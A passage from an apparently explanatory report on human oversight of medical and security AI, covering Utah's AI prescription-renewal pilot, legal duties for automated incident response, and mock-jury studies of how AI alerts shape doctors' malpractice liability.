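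Accounts of the other safeguards differ. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says that a physician must check the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which reviewers will sample about 10% at random. *Utah's Experiment* instead describes a review of the first 250 patients. If that means 250 in total, doctors might see little more than one renewal per drug. Even if doctors checked 250 renewals in each class and found no serious errors, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 1.2%.

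State and federal law would not normally let AI handle prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). In July, Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026) reported that Utah's medical board wanted the state's AI prescription pilot stopped. That month, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that doctors were still reviewing every order, though Doctronic expected to fully automate renewals soon. The five members of the pilot's oversight board were AI specialists, and none were doctors.

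The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether Doctronic should have to review the records kept by a patient's usual clinic. Without them, the software could miss something the patient forgot to mention, such as a recent kidney problem that makes the usual dose unsafe.

### Few such duties for security teams

Security teams have no general duty to let a person choose the response to an alert. The EU's NIS2 directive requires hospitals and many other important organisations to be able to handle cyber incidents, and to send an early warning of a serious one within 24 hours. Senior managers must approve and oversee the organisation's security measures, but nobody has to approve each response. American privacy rules require hospitals to respond to suspected security incidents, but they don't specify whether a person or a machine should do it.

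The AI Act will change little here. It treats some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk, but a recital, which guides how courts read the law, excludes components used solely for cyber security. So the software monitoring the payroll clerk's account would normally fall outside Article 14.

Security teams face legal pressure mostly to act quickly. Britain's data protection regulator criticised Capita for taking 58 hours to isolate a computer, and would have had little reason to object if software had isolated it in seconds.

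The cyber security framework from NIST, the US standards agency, lists both automatic action by security tools and action chosen by responders among its examples of how to contain an incident. Cyber agencies are more cautious about industrial equipment, where a mistake could injure people. In December 2025, agencies from the United States, Australia and several other countries advised operators of such equipment to keep people involved in decisions, and warned against letting language models make safety decisions.

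### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

Real lawsuits over medical AI are still scarce, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. Michael Bernstein and colleagues gave more than 1,300 people two cases in which a patient sued a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain, and in the other, an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied what people learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives these results for the brain scan:

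| What the mock jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, with an error rate for its negative results | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

Jurors were much more likely to blame the radiologist when the AI had given a correct warning, although the radiologist's mistake was the same in every version. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as "magic" and are more sympathetic to radiologists once they learn that it makes errors.

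Like investigators after a security breach, the jurors already knew the outcome, and they didn't see the false alarms that a radiologist might have rightly dismissed the same week.

The way a radiologist works with the AI also affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people judged a similar case in which the AI had correctly flagged bleeding. The radiologist saw no bleeding, and the patient received a clot-dissolving drug that made the bleeding worse (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). 75% of participants sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan only once, with the AI's result already visible, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it first without the AI and then again with it.

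Reading the scan first, a form of cognitive forcing, helped the defence even though the radiologist missed the bleeding on both readings. In the heart-sound experiment, answering first did not make doctors more accurate overall, so a hospital could adopt the procedure to protect its staff in court without making patients safer. The mock-jury study did not test whether reading twice helps the defence when the AI also misses the bleeding.

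Jurors may also judge a choice of treatment by whether the AI agreed with it. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, described a patient with ovarian cancer who came to harm after chemotherapy. The AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had either accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. These are the averages for 1,202 American adults, arranged by the dose the patient received:

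| Dose the doctor gave | The AI recommended this dose | The AI recommended the other dose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Nonstandard | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The rating was 0.42 points higher when the doctor gave the dose the AI recommended, whether or not that dose was standard, and 0.29 points higher when the doctor gave the standard dose. A doctor who rejects advice to give the standard dose therefore gets neither increase. A doctor who gives the standard dose against the AI's advice loses the first increase but gets the second, which may be why Tacconelli and colleagues found no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice.

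German courts rely heavily on medical experts, so the researchers also surveyed 248 German physicians. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated rejecting standard advice (5.31) lower than accepting it (6.03). Even the lowest average in either group was above the middle of the scale, so participants didn't generally consider it unreasonable to override the AI. The experiment used only one case and asked for a rating instead of a verdict.

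### Why overriding an alert can be riskier for the doctor

These results suggest that a doctor may have a personal reason to follow an alert even when it is probably false. Suppose that treating a real problem prevents 30 units of harm to the patient, and treating a false alarm causes 10. The action threshold is 10/40, or 25%. If the doctor counts the risk of being sued for dismissing a correct alert as another 20 units of harm, the doctor's threshold falls to 10/60, or about 17%. When the chance of a real problem is between 17% and 25%, the doctor will treat, although waiting would be better for the patient.

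This weakens the independent judgement that Arizona's law requires and the FDA's test assumes. A doctor may be free to override the AI but fear having to explain that decision to a jury. An alert could then lead the doctor to give more treatment than they would have chosen without it, while the hospital's records still show a human decision.

Doctors can also fear being sued for following the AI. All ten physicians interviewed for *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) worried about relying on AI without thinking critically, which could count as negligence. A theoretical model in *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) predicts that doctors who face intermediate levels of liability may use AI too little because they fear being blamed. Doctors may use it too much at high levels, because the threat of liability also pushes developers to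 make the AI more accurate.

Doctors override most drug warnings, so fear of lawsuits doesn't make them follow every alert. That fear may matter more when a warning concerns a serious illness and leaves a lasting record. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some hospitals permanently store AI findings with the patient's images, so a lawyer could later find a warning that the radiologist dismissed.

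Doctors could record why they overrode an alert, which would help a hospital learn when overriding was right. But one of the ten physicians said of documenting whether they accepted or rejected AI advice, "if there's a lawsuit, I don't know what the legal implications would be".
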